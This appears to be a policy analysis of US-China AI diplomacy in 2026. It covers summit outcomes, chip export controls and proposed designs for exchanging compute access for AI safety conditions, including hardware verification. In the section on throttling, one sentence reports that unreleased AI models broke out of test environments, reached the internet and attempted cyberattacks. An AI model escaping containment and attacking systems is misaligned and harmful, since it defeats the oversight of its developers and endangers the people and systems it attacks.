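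The leaders also disagreed about how much more to do. Xi told Trump that AI "must be kept under human control" and that the two countries should jointly prevent its misuse, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. He took this position in the same month that Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, announced they were slowing their own work.

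### Minimum guardrails in Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent raised expectations for the next summit by saying he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Pre-release testing had not been part of the September announcement, and discussing it would have brought the talks closer to the work developers do to make a model safe.

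Trump's account from Shenzhen on 19 November was vaguer. He told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Without a definition, neither government could tell whether the other had met the minimum.

On the same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. He could reject global rules and still support a few limits agreed with China. But his stated worry, that regulation could hamper innovation, also applies to any bilateral limit strict enough to change what developers do.

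Xinhua did not mention guardrails. It reported that Xi called on the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination against the risks of AI and to make sure that it always stays under human control, but it did not list this among the things the leaders had agreed. The agency published two English versions on the same day, one about "safety risks" and the other about "security risks", probably because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both. The ambiguity could cause trouble in future talks, because an American official might take AI safety to mean preventing accidents and misuse, while a Chinese official could reasonably include the danger of relying on a rival's chips.

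### Humans in military decisions

Bessent made the most specific claim about Shenzhen the next day. In an interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the leaders had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He also gave a narrower version, that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

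The broad and narrow versions would have quite different effects. A warship's defences may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, and navies have long had systems that can fire without waiting for a person. The broad version would seem to forbid this, while the narrow one would allow it because shooting down a missile is not a major operation. Even the narrow version does not define what counts as being involved. A commander might study each target, or approve a thousand targets in a few minutes because the computer recommended them.

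The nuclear understanding of 2024 was much clearer because it concerned one decision that governments already reserve for a few people. Both leaders also affirmed it. Xinhua's account of Shenzhen does not mention military decisions, although Xi's phrase about human control is broad enough to include them. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by late November neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

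### The exchange planned for November

It is unclear whether officials held the separate AI dialogue that the two governments had promised for November. EconoTimes still described it as due on the 17th, two days before the leaders met. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so the governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the follow-up. Neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's interview describes a session between AI officials, and no results appear to have become public by early December. Officials may still have met privately.

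Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The table shows what each government reported from the first three meetings.

| Meeting | Reported by both | Only in American accounts | Only in Chinese accounts | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 2026 | The leaders discussed AI | "Standard guardrails"; a protocol to keep models from non-state actors | A formal announcement of a dialogue between governments | Greer said the two sides did not discuss export controls |
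| Washington, September 2026 | An incident channel; an AI dialogue in November | A shared name for AI | Xi's call to prevent misuse jointly and keep AI under human control | Greer said the talks excluded export controls |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | The leaders discussed AI | "Minimum guardrails"; human involvement in military decisions | Xi's call for closer coordination on AI risks | The United States tightened its controls three days earlier |

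The incident channel is the only new arrangement that both governments have confirmed. None of the items is known to be legally binding.

### How American officials kept chips out

Greer said after the Beijing summit that the two sides had not discussed chip export controls, but Trump said that he and Xi had talked about the H200. These statements could both be true if the leaders discussed sales that Washington had already approved without negotiating over the rules. Huang had joined Trump's delegation at the last minute, during a stop in Alaska, so both sides were almost certainly thinking about chips.

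In September, Greer said explicitly that the New York talks did not cover controls on AI chips or the equipment for making them. Stanciuc says Beijing had wanted to reopen these controls more consistently than anything else. After Shenzhen, Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, and credited Trump with taking a "very firm line".

AI safety and chip controls were separated much more by agenda than by who handled them. Bessent proposed the incident channel to He Lifeng, with whom he also negotiated the trade truce, and they discussed AI during a round of trade talks. In November Bessent's department helped direct the new rule on rented chips, so the official offering China cooperation on AI risk was also helping to restrict its access to compute.

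This arrangement also risked repeating the problem of Geneva. MacCarthy and Schonander had urged both governments to send senior officials and technical experts. The four officials named in reports of the New York meeting were responsible for finance, the economy or trade. Lower-level teams, which may have included specialists, continued the talks the next day, but the governments have not said who will run the AI dialogue.

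### What China wants from AI cooperation

China usually treats access to technology as part of AI governance. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at an event in Shanghai in July 2025, calls for countries to test AI systems and assess their risks, but also to build more data centres and computing power and help poorer countries obtain them. Premier Li Qiang complained at the same event about a shortage of AI chips. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China had opposed using technological monopolies and unilateral coercion to disrupt the AI supply chain, an obvious reference to American export controls.

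China argues that rules for a technology are unfair if the countries that lead in it both write the rules and decide who may have it. It has taken this argument to developing countries under the name of "capacity-building", which means helping them with training, infrastructure and access to models. The UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on capacity-building by consensus in July 2024. At the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, according to Asia Times.

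These partnerships bring Chinese companies customers and add support for the principle that any discussion of AI safety should include access. That principle would help China too, since it is the main target of the American controls.

Xi made a mild version of the argument at the White House, saying the two countries should draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other", which is hard to do while one restricts the other's access to chips. But no published account describes China refusing to discuss safety until it got more compute. It agreed to the incident channel a few days after Greer ruled out any discussion of export controls, so it evidently saw some value in the channel itself or thought it would give up very little by agreeing.

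Chinese commentators were more suspicious. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become a way to contain China. Asia Times reported that other commentators believed the Trump administration wanted to discuss AI because it feared China was getting ahead. They expected Washington to tighten its controls whatever happened at the summit, and it did so within two months.

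Some American proposals give grounds for the suspicion that the United States wants to use safety to preserve its lead. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wrote that the talks should aim for agreements that would "likely place some constraints on China's development of AI", but he envisaged only "modest constraints" on American capabilities. He may have good reasons for the difference, but a Chinese reader could easily take it as evidence of that motive.

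Open-source models are a particular worry because anyone can download and change them, and the developer can't take them back if a danger appears later. Nearly all Chinese models are open-source, so a strict safety standard for releasing weights would affect Chinese companies far more than American companies that keep their best models on their own servers. MacCarthy and Schonander warned that China would see pressure on this point as a disguised attempt to make it less competitive.

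### Whether the separation helped

#### The case for keeping chips out

MacCarthy and Schonander think the talks should be regular meetings where specialists from both governments share what they know about testing models and reducing risks, not a negotiation. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this approach "parallel". Each country tests its models because it considers testing sensible, without waiting for the other to do the same or give something in return.

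Chips illustrate their concern about bargaining. If China tested its models only in exchange for H200s, it would have a reason to stop testing whenever the United States withdrew a licence. It would also have a reason to hold back safety measures it would otherwise have taken, so that it could bargain with them later. MacCarthy and Schonander specifically reject offering China more powerful chips in return for limits on its open-source models.

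People who disagree about export controls can agree to keep them out of AI safety talks. McGuire wants to tighten the controls to keep the largest possible lead over China, but he also wants the talks to leave them out. He argued that even stricter controls would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". Before the September summit, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, advised Trump in *Xi Comes to Washington* not to give up lasting strategic advantages for temporary diplomatic gains.

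Events in November tested McGuire's prediction. Three days after the United States issued its rule on rented chips, Xi still called for closer coordination on AI risks. The leaders discussed safety despite the chip dispute, which is some evidence that separating the two issues worked. But this was a fairly easy test, because neither leader was asking the other to do anything difficult. If the officials' dialogue turns out to have been postponed because of the rule, that would be evidence that the separation failed.

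#### What the United States could have gained by including them

The drawback of parallel action is that each country does only what it already wanted to do. That may be enough for sharing a technique that makes models harder to misuse, since both benefit, but it is unlikely to persuade a government to delay a model it thinks will give it an advantage. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

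The talks have produced less than some analysts hoped. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thought in the summer that the two governments could define red lines for AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological weapons and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander considered this too ambitious for the next phase. By December they looked right, because the governments had a channel for incidents but had not publicly defined what counted as one.

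Offering chips would not necessarily have gained much more from Beijing, which was already rationing the H200. Bessent noted a "paucity of orders from the Chinese". But Greer also excluded chipmaking equipment, which China really wanted.

The larger obstacle was that Trump did not want stricter limits on AI, so Washington had little to ask for in exchange for chips. Xi was the one who publicly asked for more safeguards. He may have been posturing, and the US could have tested this by proposing concrete limits on Chinese developers, but American officials made no such proposal in public, with or without an offer of chips. Keeping the safety talks separate from the chip question therefore gave up leverage, but the administration showed no sign of wanting to use it.

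Supporters of the talks can still point to a modest benefit. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make the relationship more durable. Officials who know each other will find it easier to negotiate if their leaders later want something more ambitious.

#### The connection that remains

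Even with chips off the agenda, information from one set of talks can affect the other. If a Chinese company lost control of an AI agent running on rented American chips, and China reported it through the new channel, American officials would have evidence for restricting rented chips further, since they justified the November rule partly by the danger of cyberattacks.

A careful Chinese official would think of this before sending the warning, and might say nothing or wait until the company had fixed the problem. The delay could make the channel useless in an emergency, when the first few hours matter most. The United States could reduce the risk by promising not to use the warnings as grounds for new export controls. It has made no such promise in public, and China might not believe one, because Bessent is involved in both subjects.

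## What an exchange of chip access for lower AI risk would need

American officials kept chips out of the AI safety talks, so nobody found out whether China would accept limits on AI in return for compute. Researchers have proposed several ways to arrange such an exchange. In all of them, China has to trust that its access to compute will last, and the United States needs a way to check that China is complying.

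### When linking two issues helps

Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that in most well-known cases of linkage, a country seemed to be using its power on one issue to get its way on another. They were more interested in linkage as a kind of trade. If two governments care most about different issues, each can give way on the one it cares less about, and both gain.

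*Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) showed that adding an issue to a negotiation can create a "zone of possible agreement", a set of deals that both sides prefer to no deal. Adding an issue can also shrink or destroy an existing zone.

Musgrave (2010), in *Entangling Alliances*, gives a neat example of how a package can end a deadlock. Imagine two policies, each on a scale from 0 to 1. One party wants both at 1 and the other wants both at 0. The first policy now stands at 0.75 and the second at 0.25. Neither can move by itself, because any change takes it further from what one party wants, and that party refuses. But moving both to 0.5 leaves each party better off. Each was 0.75 away from its goal on one policy and 0.25 away on the other, and is now 0.5 away on both. Musgrave measures dissatisfaction as straight-line distance, which falls from 0.79 to 0.71:

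$$\sqrt{0.75^2 + 0.25^2} \approx 0.79 \qquad \sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.71$$

One large disappointment matters more than two moderate ones. This could apply to chips and AI safety, since Chinese developers have much less compute than they want and American officials have very little assurance that Chinese models are safe.

Musgrave's main historical case is President Richard Nixon's dispute with Japan over textiles between 1969 and 1972. Nixon wanted Japan to limit its textile exports, and Japan wanted the return of Okinawa, which the United States had occupied since the Second World War. Nixon linked the two and got his limits. Japan could be fairly sure of keeping Okinawa because the United States could hardly take it back, whereas a chip licence is much easier to reverse.

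Linkage can also prevent an agreement that was within reach. Both governments wanted the AI incident channel of September 2026. If American officials had tied it to H200 sales, members of Congress who oppose the sales would have had a reason to attack the channel too, and Beijing might have rejected the package because it was rationing the chips anyway. Packages are also harder to negotiate, and one on chips and safety would need people who understand export licensing, chip production and the testing of AI models. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) notes that the early work on linkage warned about these transaction costs.

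### A simple test for both governments

China has reason to accept a safety condition if

$$p \times V > C$$

where V is the value to China of access to compute, p is the chance that the access lasts and C is the cost of meeting the condition. The United States has reason to make the offer if

$$q \times R > L$$

where R is the reduction in AI risk if China complies, q is the chance that it does and L is the security loss from giving China more compute. A deal needs both. The numbers in this table are invented and have no particular unit.

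| Invented case | p | V | p × V | C | Does China accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China values the access and can rely on it | 0.8 | 10 | 8 | 4 | Yes |
| The United States may soon withdraw it | 0.3 | 10 | 3 | 4 | No |
| China has good substitutes | 0.8 | 4 | 3.2 | 4 | No |

Suppose that R is 10 and L is 3 for the United States. The offer is worthwhile if the chance of compliance is 0.6, because 0.6 × 10 is 6, which is more than 3, but not if the chance is 0.2, because 0.2 × 10 is only 2.

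V and R include only what the deal adds. If China can already buy H200s without a safety condition, a conditional offer of H200s adds no value for it. Likewise, the United States gains nothing by trading chip access for tests that Chinese developers would have done anyway.

The test assumes that China bears the whole cost even if its access ends early. It could instead comply in stages and stop if the United States stopped delivering. China would then bear the cost only while it was benefiting, and its expected gain would be p × (V − C). In the case that failed because access was unreliable, this is 0.3 × (10 − 4) = 1.8, so the deal becomes worth accepting. Small instalments can therefore offset a lot of distrust. They don't help with costs that China can't recover, such as the months a developer loses by delaying a model, or what foreign inspectors learn about its methods.

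A harder problem is that the chips that would help China most tend to be the ones American officials most want to withhold. Rhodium Group estimated that if Chinese chip production grows slowly, the United States would have 17 times as much compute in 2030 as Chinese companies could use under strict controls, and 5 times as much if Washington made deals over access. If production grows quickly, the figures are 5 times and 3 times. The United States would therefore give up more of its advantage if Chinese production grew slowly, which is also when China would most need American compute.

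One way to limit the loss is to restrict the quality of the chips on offer. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes matching exported chips to the quality of China's own and keeping the American compute advantage at a fixed, favourable level. This would cap L, but it would also cap V, since China would be getting chips much like those it can make. China might still accept a condition that is easy for it to meet.

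### Three designs

The idea of trading chips for safety dates back to at least 2023, when Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed that only buyers who accept minimum AI standards should get the most advanced American chips (recounted in Egan and Heim, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, 2023).

Belfield (2024) proposes an international agreement based on this in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose that the United States threaten "throttling" to get both countries to slow down. Another possibility, building on Egan and Heim's work, is to let Chinese companies rent compute that the provider can cut off.

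| Design | Condition | Check | Penalty | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement | National AI rules that meet international standards | Monitoring and audits by an international agency | No imports of advanced chips | China would have to join a system built by American allies |
| Threat of throttling | A slowdown in both countries | Outside access to what developers are doing | The United States restricts China's supply | China must believe the pressure will stop if it agrees |
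| Rented compute | Safety tests for customers who use large amounts | The provider's usage records | The provider switches off access | China would depend on a supply that can end at any moment |

### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposed a system modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An International AI Agency would set standards and judge whether each country's regulation meets them. The countries at the centre of the chip supply chain (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country whose regulation falls short. A country could regain access by meeting the standards again.

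The national rules would build on those that several governments had or were planning in 2024. Developers would notify their government before very large training runs, explain how they protect their models from theft, and share the results of safety tests. Over time, regulators could require a risk assessment before training and independent tests before release.

The agency could begin by checking whether companies follow their published safety policies. Later, its inspectors could visit the largest data centres and test randomly chosen chips for tampering. Belfield also proposes tracking advanced chips from the factory onwards, and thinks a registry could start with reports from just six companies, including Nvidia, TSMC and Microsoft.

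The penalty depends on chips going out of date. Belfield argues that developers can't rely on a stockpile for long because they need each new generation to stay competitive. Belfield probably overestimates how quickly a ban would hurt. AI Frontiers points out that many of the world's largest AI supercomputers still use H200s, and about 600,000 of these chips were in Hong Kong in November 2026. A country with a large stock could break the rules for a year or two before the penalty hurt much.

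Belfield thought the agency would more likely start with American allies alone, because of the general rivalry with China, Chinese anger over export controls and Western fears of espionage. He answered the objection that the agreement would antagonise China further by arguing that existing controls already cut China off from advanced chips, while his plan at least offered a way to get them back.

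That was a good reply in 2024, but the H200 decision has weakened it. China can now get licensed H200s without giving any assurance about its models, so a safety condition on that chip would look like a new restriction. The United States would have to offer Blackwell chips to give China something extra, and Congress may be about to ban their sale to China for at least 18 months.

The agreement would also need Taiwan, the Netherlands and the others to keep their export controls in place for years. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs argues that allies have less reason to cooperate on controls that Washington might trade away, and that companies will keep their Chinese business in the hope that the controls will ease. Both effects make any bargain over chips, including one for safety, less favorable to the United States. A published standard that applied equally to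 every importer would do less damage than a private deal with Beijing, because allies would know in advance what could lead to a sale.

### Threatening to throttle China's supply

Goldstein and Salib wrote after the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower AI development and unreleased models had broken out of test environments, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks. They argue that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten to restrict China's supplies to reach a deal in which both countries slow down. Compute is the obvious supply to restrict, since BIS could stop licensing both H200s and rented chips.

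Their premise is plausible because freezing both countries' compute at the current ratio of roughly nine to one would mean China agreeing to stay far behind. That makes C very high. An offer of a few more chips would hardly cover it, whereas a threat would make refusal worse.

For a threat, the test needs two probabilities. Let t be the chance that the United States throttles China if it refuses, and s the chance that it does so even if China agrees. China has reason to agree if

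$$(t - s) \times V > C$$

With the same invented values of 10 for V and 4 for C, if t is 0.9 and s is 0.2, agreeing is worth 7 to China, which is more than C, so the threat succeeds. If s is 0.6, agreeing is worth only 3 and the threat fails, although the United States is just as likely to carry it out. American officials tend to worry about whether China takes their threats seriously, but here they would also have to convince China that they would stop if it agreed.

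Such an exchange would be difficult because many Americans who favour slowing AI development also want tight controls on China during the slowdown. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls believe the United States can risk slowing down only if China slows in parallel, and they see this as a reason for the tightest possible controls. If Washington plans to restrict China's chip access during the slowdown regardless, it can't offer that access in return for China's agreement.

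Chinese experts quoted by Qi (2026) in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* said that Americans who want to slow AI and those who refuse both aim to contain China. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) report that China's foreign ministry dismissed the September appeals as "fearmongering". Singer thinks this position could change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

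China could also retaliate by restricting rare earth exports again. The United States would need larger stocks of rare earth magnets, or other suppliers, before it could hold out through a long dispute.

A slowdown would be hard to check even if both governments wanted one. Leicht notes that American companies have not agreed what it would mean. It could be a limit on what models can do, or on how much compute developers use to build new models rather than run existing ones. The leading suggestion for enforcing it, from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, is to place independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access to unreleased models, logs and internal messages. Neither DeepSeek nor OpenAI seems likely to give that access to an evaluator from the other country. Each country could appoint its own evaluators, but then the other would have to trust their reports.

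The United States would also have to want a slowdown. Trump has shown no interest in one, and in September the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that a moratorium would give China the competitive edge. For now, the United States would be threatening China to obtain a slowdown it has not accepted for itself.

### Renting compute instead of selling chips

Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that American cloud providers should have to identify customers who use very large amounts of compute and report the risky ones to the government. Banks do something similar to catch money launderers. Egan and Heim wanted to close a gap in the export controls without banning compute rentals altogether. They argued that rentals are easier to control than sales because a cloud provider knows how much compute each customer uses and can shut off access at any time.

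The provider can work out how much computation a customer has used from its bills. An H200 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour on 16-bit numbers, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for roughly 290 days. The provider could warn a customer as it approached the limit, then require the results of specified safety tests before supplying more. The safety tests would add to Egan and Heim's scheme, which mainly concerns who the customers are.

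A customer could evade the limit by splitting its work among several providers, unless the providers shared their records. Chinese companies could also do the most sensitive training on chips they own. A provider that counts chip-hours knows how much computing a customer did, but not what model resulted or whether the customer tested it honestly.

The larger difficulty is that the power to cut off access, which reduces both L and p, makes the arrangement safer for the United States but less reliable for China, whose officials have spent two years trying to escape this kind of dependence. A notice period might help if Beijing believed the United States would honor it. The United States could promise a year's warning before ending access for political reasons, but keep the right to suspend a customer immediately for breaking the safety terms.

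Rentals have a practical advantage over sales because companies can rent chips abroad without Beijing approving an import. Chinese companies already relied heavily on overseas data centres before the November rule, so the demand clearly exists. Many of those data centres now need an American licence to keep serving them, and BIS could make safety tests by large customers a condition of the licence. Chinese officials could order companies to refuse, but that would deprive the companies of compute during a shortage.

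### What hardware checks can verify today

Most of these designs assume that somebody can find out what chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a computer scientist's review of 20 possible mechanisms, rates how close each is to practical use. The table shows the ones that matter most for a deal with China.

| What a government might want to know or control | Method | Readiness in April 2026 |
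|---|---|---|
| Is there a large undeclared data centre? | Power use and infrared images | Usable now for rough detection |
| Are the declared chips in the building? | On-site inspection | Usable now |
| Is a cooperative cloud customer training AI? | Patterns of power and network use | Usable now |
| Where is a particular chip? | Timing of signals | Near term |
| How many operations has a chip done? | A secure counter on the chip | Needs research and development |
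| Did a developer run a particular safety test? | A sealed area of the chip that signs a record | Needs research and development |
| Have several governments approved a training run? | Shared cryptographic keys | Speculative |

Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty needs most are the least mature. Methods that work today can find buildings and count chips, and software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative conditions. Nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who deliberately disguise their work.

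Location checks are the most promising of the methods that are nearly ready. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds of a request from a server in Singapore is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would cost less than $1 million over several years. But the system would show only where a chip was, not whether it was being used to recommend videos or to train a model to attack computer networks.

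To find out which, a government would need something like a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the chip that even the chip's owner can't interfere with. In principle, this environment could run an agreed safety test on a model and sign the result without revealing the model's weights. Nvidia's H100 already has a basic version. According to Ansari, current versions don't work across many chips, while large training runs use thousands. Researchers have also repeatedly broken into similar features on ordinary processors.

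A secure counter on each chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and then another four years to reach enough data centres. A deal that relied on these counters could not work properly until about 2031, even if chipmakers had started when Ansari's review came out.

Even with better hardware, developers could easily get around a limit on training compute. They could stay below it by training a small model on a large model's answers, or by letting the finished model use more compute for each answer. A signed record that a model passed a test would also be of little use if the test were poor.

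Ansari argues that the checks only need to ensure that tampering leaves evidence, not make cheating impossible. Nuclear inspectors work to roughly the same standard. This is reasonable as long as someone finds the evidence in time. An inspector who discovers after six months that a company secretly trained a dangerous model has proved a violation, but too late to prevent the training.

China has its own reasons to distrust such hardware, having accused Nvidia of building tracking and remote shutdown into the H20. Some engineers have suggested requiring a majority of participating governments to approve before anyone can disable a chip. China would then have less to fear from a sudden American decision, but the United States would lose a quick way to enforce the deal, so p would rise and q would fall.

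### The nuclear comparison

Belfield's model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear facilities. In return, they can share in civilian nuclear technology. Suppliers may not export nuclear material to them without these inspections.

Like enriched uranium, AI chips are costly, hard to make and necessary for the dangerous activity. The supply of AI chips is even more concentrated. According to Belfield, 6 to 59 manufacturers make each type of equipment controlled by the main group of nuclear suppliers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

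The comparison is weakest for China. The treaty's safeguards were mainly for countries without nuclear weapons, and it let the existing nuclear powers, including China, keep theirs. China is already one of the two leading powers in AI, so its position is closer to the Soviet Union's in arms control than to that of a country buying its first reactor. The two superpowers reached agreements, but Soviet objections to inspectors delayed them for years. The agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other methods that each side could use without the other's help. Satellite images can show where a data centre is but not what its chips are calculating.

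Uranium is also easier to inspect than AI chips. Most power reactors use fuel with less than 5 per cent of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while weapons typically need about 90 per cent, and an inspector can measure the difference. An H200 chip, by contrast, can be switched from harmless to dangerous work within a day.

Some Chinese officials and advisers see the Cold War as a warning against coordinating with Washington. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts a meeting in Beijing at which an American pointed out that Washington and Moscow had taken more than a decade to build nuclear coordination. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," his Chinese counterpart replied. Arms control hardly caused the Soviet collapse, but anyone who believes it did will be suspicious of an American safety proposal.

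### What 2025 suggests about the chances

#### The pessimistic reading

Late in the Biden administration, Just Security described a choice for American policy between controlling compute, spreading it around the world and using it to win diplomatic concessions. Trump did seek concessions from China, but not on AI safety. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* lists the Trump administration's immediate concerns as TikTok, critical minerals and magnets, and soybean sales. In return for allowing chip exports, Washington mostly asked Nvidia for money. China did not ask for an exchange involving safety either.

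China then restricted access to the chips it was offered. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argued that the United States had received little in return for chips that China did not want. Pessimists conclude that the two governments will always put more urgent matters ahead of safety when they bargain over compute, and that offering chips wouldn't gain the United States much anyway.

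Nobody asked for a safety condition, which is strong evidence of the priorities of 2025 but tells us very little about how China would have answered. The rationing is better evidence because it was Beijing's response to an actual offer. It shows that V was low for chips sold outright, at least beyond the first 200,000 or so.

#### The optimistic reading

Optimists can point out that American controls turned out to be negotiable, which few people expected under Biden. BIS already requires outside testing and checks on remote users under its H200 licences, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, so a safety condition would not need a new legal system. By September 2026, concern about catastrophe had also put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to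 slow down AI* (2026).

The first of these arguments is weaker than it seems. A government that eases its controls for a price can make an offer, but it has shown that it changes its mind quickly, so a buyer will lower p. The licence terms are a useful precedent for drafting an agreement but much less useful for enforcing one. BIS relies heavily on what exporters tell it, and it approved two buyers whose offices turned out to be empty. If it checked safety tests in the same way, q would be low.

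The leaders' interest in AI risk is the most encouraging change since 2025, because it makes a request for safety measures at least conceivable. So far, though, they have agreed on very little that would require either of them to give something up.

The pessimists have the better case on selling chips like the H200, because Beijing wants only a limited number and the United States can't recover them if China breaks the deal. The optimists' case is better for rented compute, where Chinese demand is strong and the United States could cut off access immediately if China broke the deal.

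#### Keeping safety out of the bargaining

In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2026) argues that governments shouldn't exchange tariff truces and chip access for promises about risks that cross borders. She wants the US and China to aim instead for enough visibility that each knows what the other fears and what it is doing about it. Otherwise, she argues, each will assume that the other is sacrificing safety to win, and will speed up.

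Her argument depends on Chinese self-interest, and some evidence supports it. According to figures she cites from Concordia AI, a research group, the monthly number of Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. Chinese researchers did this work without an offer of chips. Offering chips in exchange for safety could weaken the motive of self-interest, as MacCarthy and Schonander also warned. It would also give Chinese officials more reason to suspect that safety was a pretext for controlling their industry, a suspicion that Thorbecke considers the main obstacle to cooperation.

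Those who favor leverage argue that talks without it yield little, because each government does only what it already wanted to do. Three summits in 2026 produced an incident channel and some undefined guardrails. Goldstein and Salib argue for a threat because they believe China won't accept second place out of goodwill.

Both arguments are right, but about different measures. Incident reports and shared testing methods are worth having for their own sake, and tying them to chips could only put them at risk. China would give up so much by accepting a slowdown, or foreign inspection of a leading developer, that Beijing seems unlikely to agree without a large reward or a serious threat.

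Companies have neglected some easier measures that fall between these extremes. According to Concordia's figures, only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety test results with any model they released over the past year. BIS could require its largest rental customers to publish such results. This would take the companies little effort, and anyone could check whether they had done it, without inspectors or new hardware. It would improve safety only modestly, because a company can publish the results of an easy test. But about half of those developers would have to change their practice, and the United States could end the arrangement without having handed over any chips.
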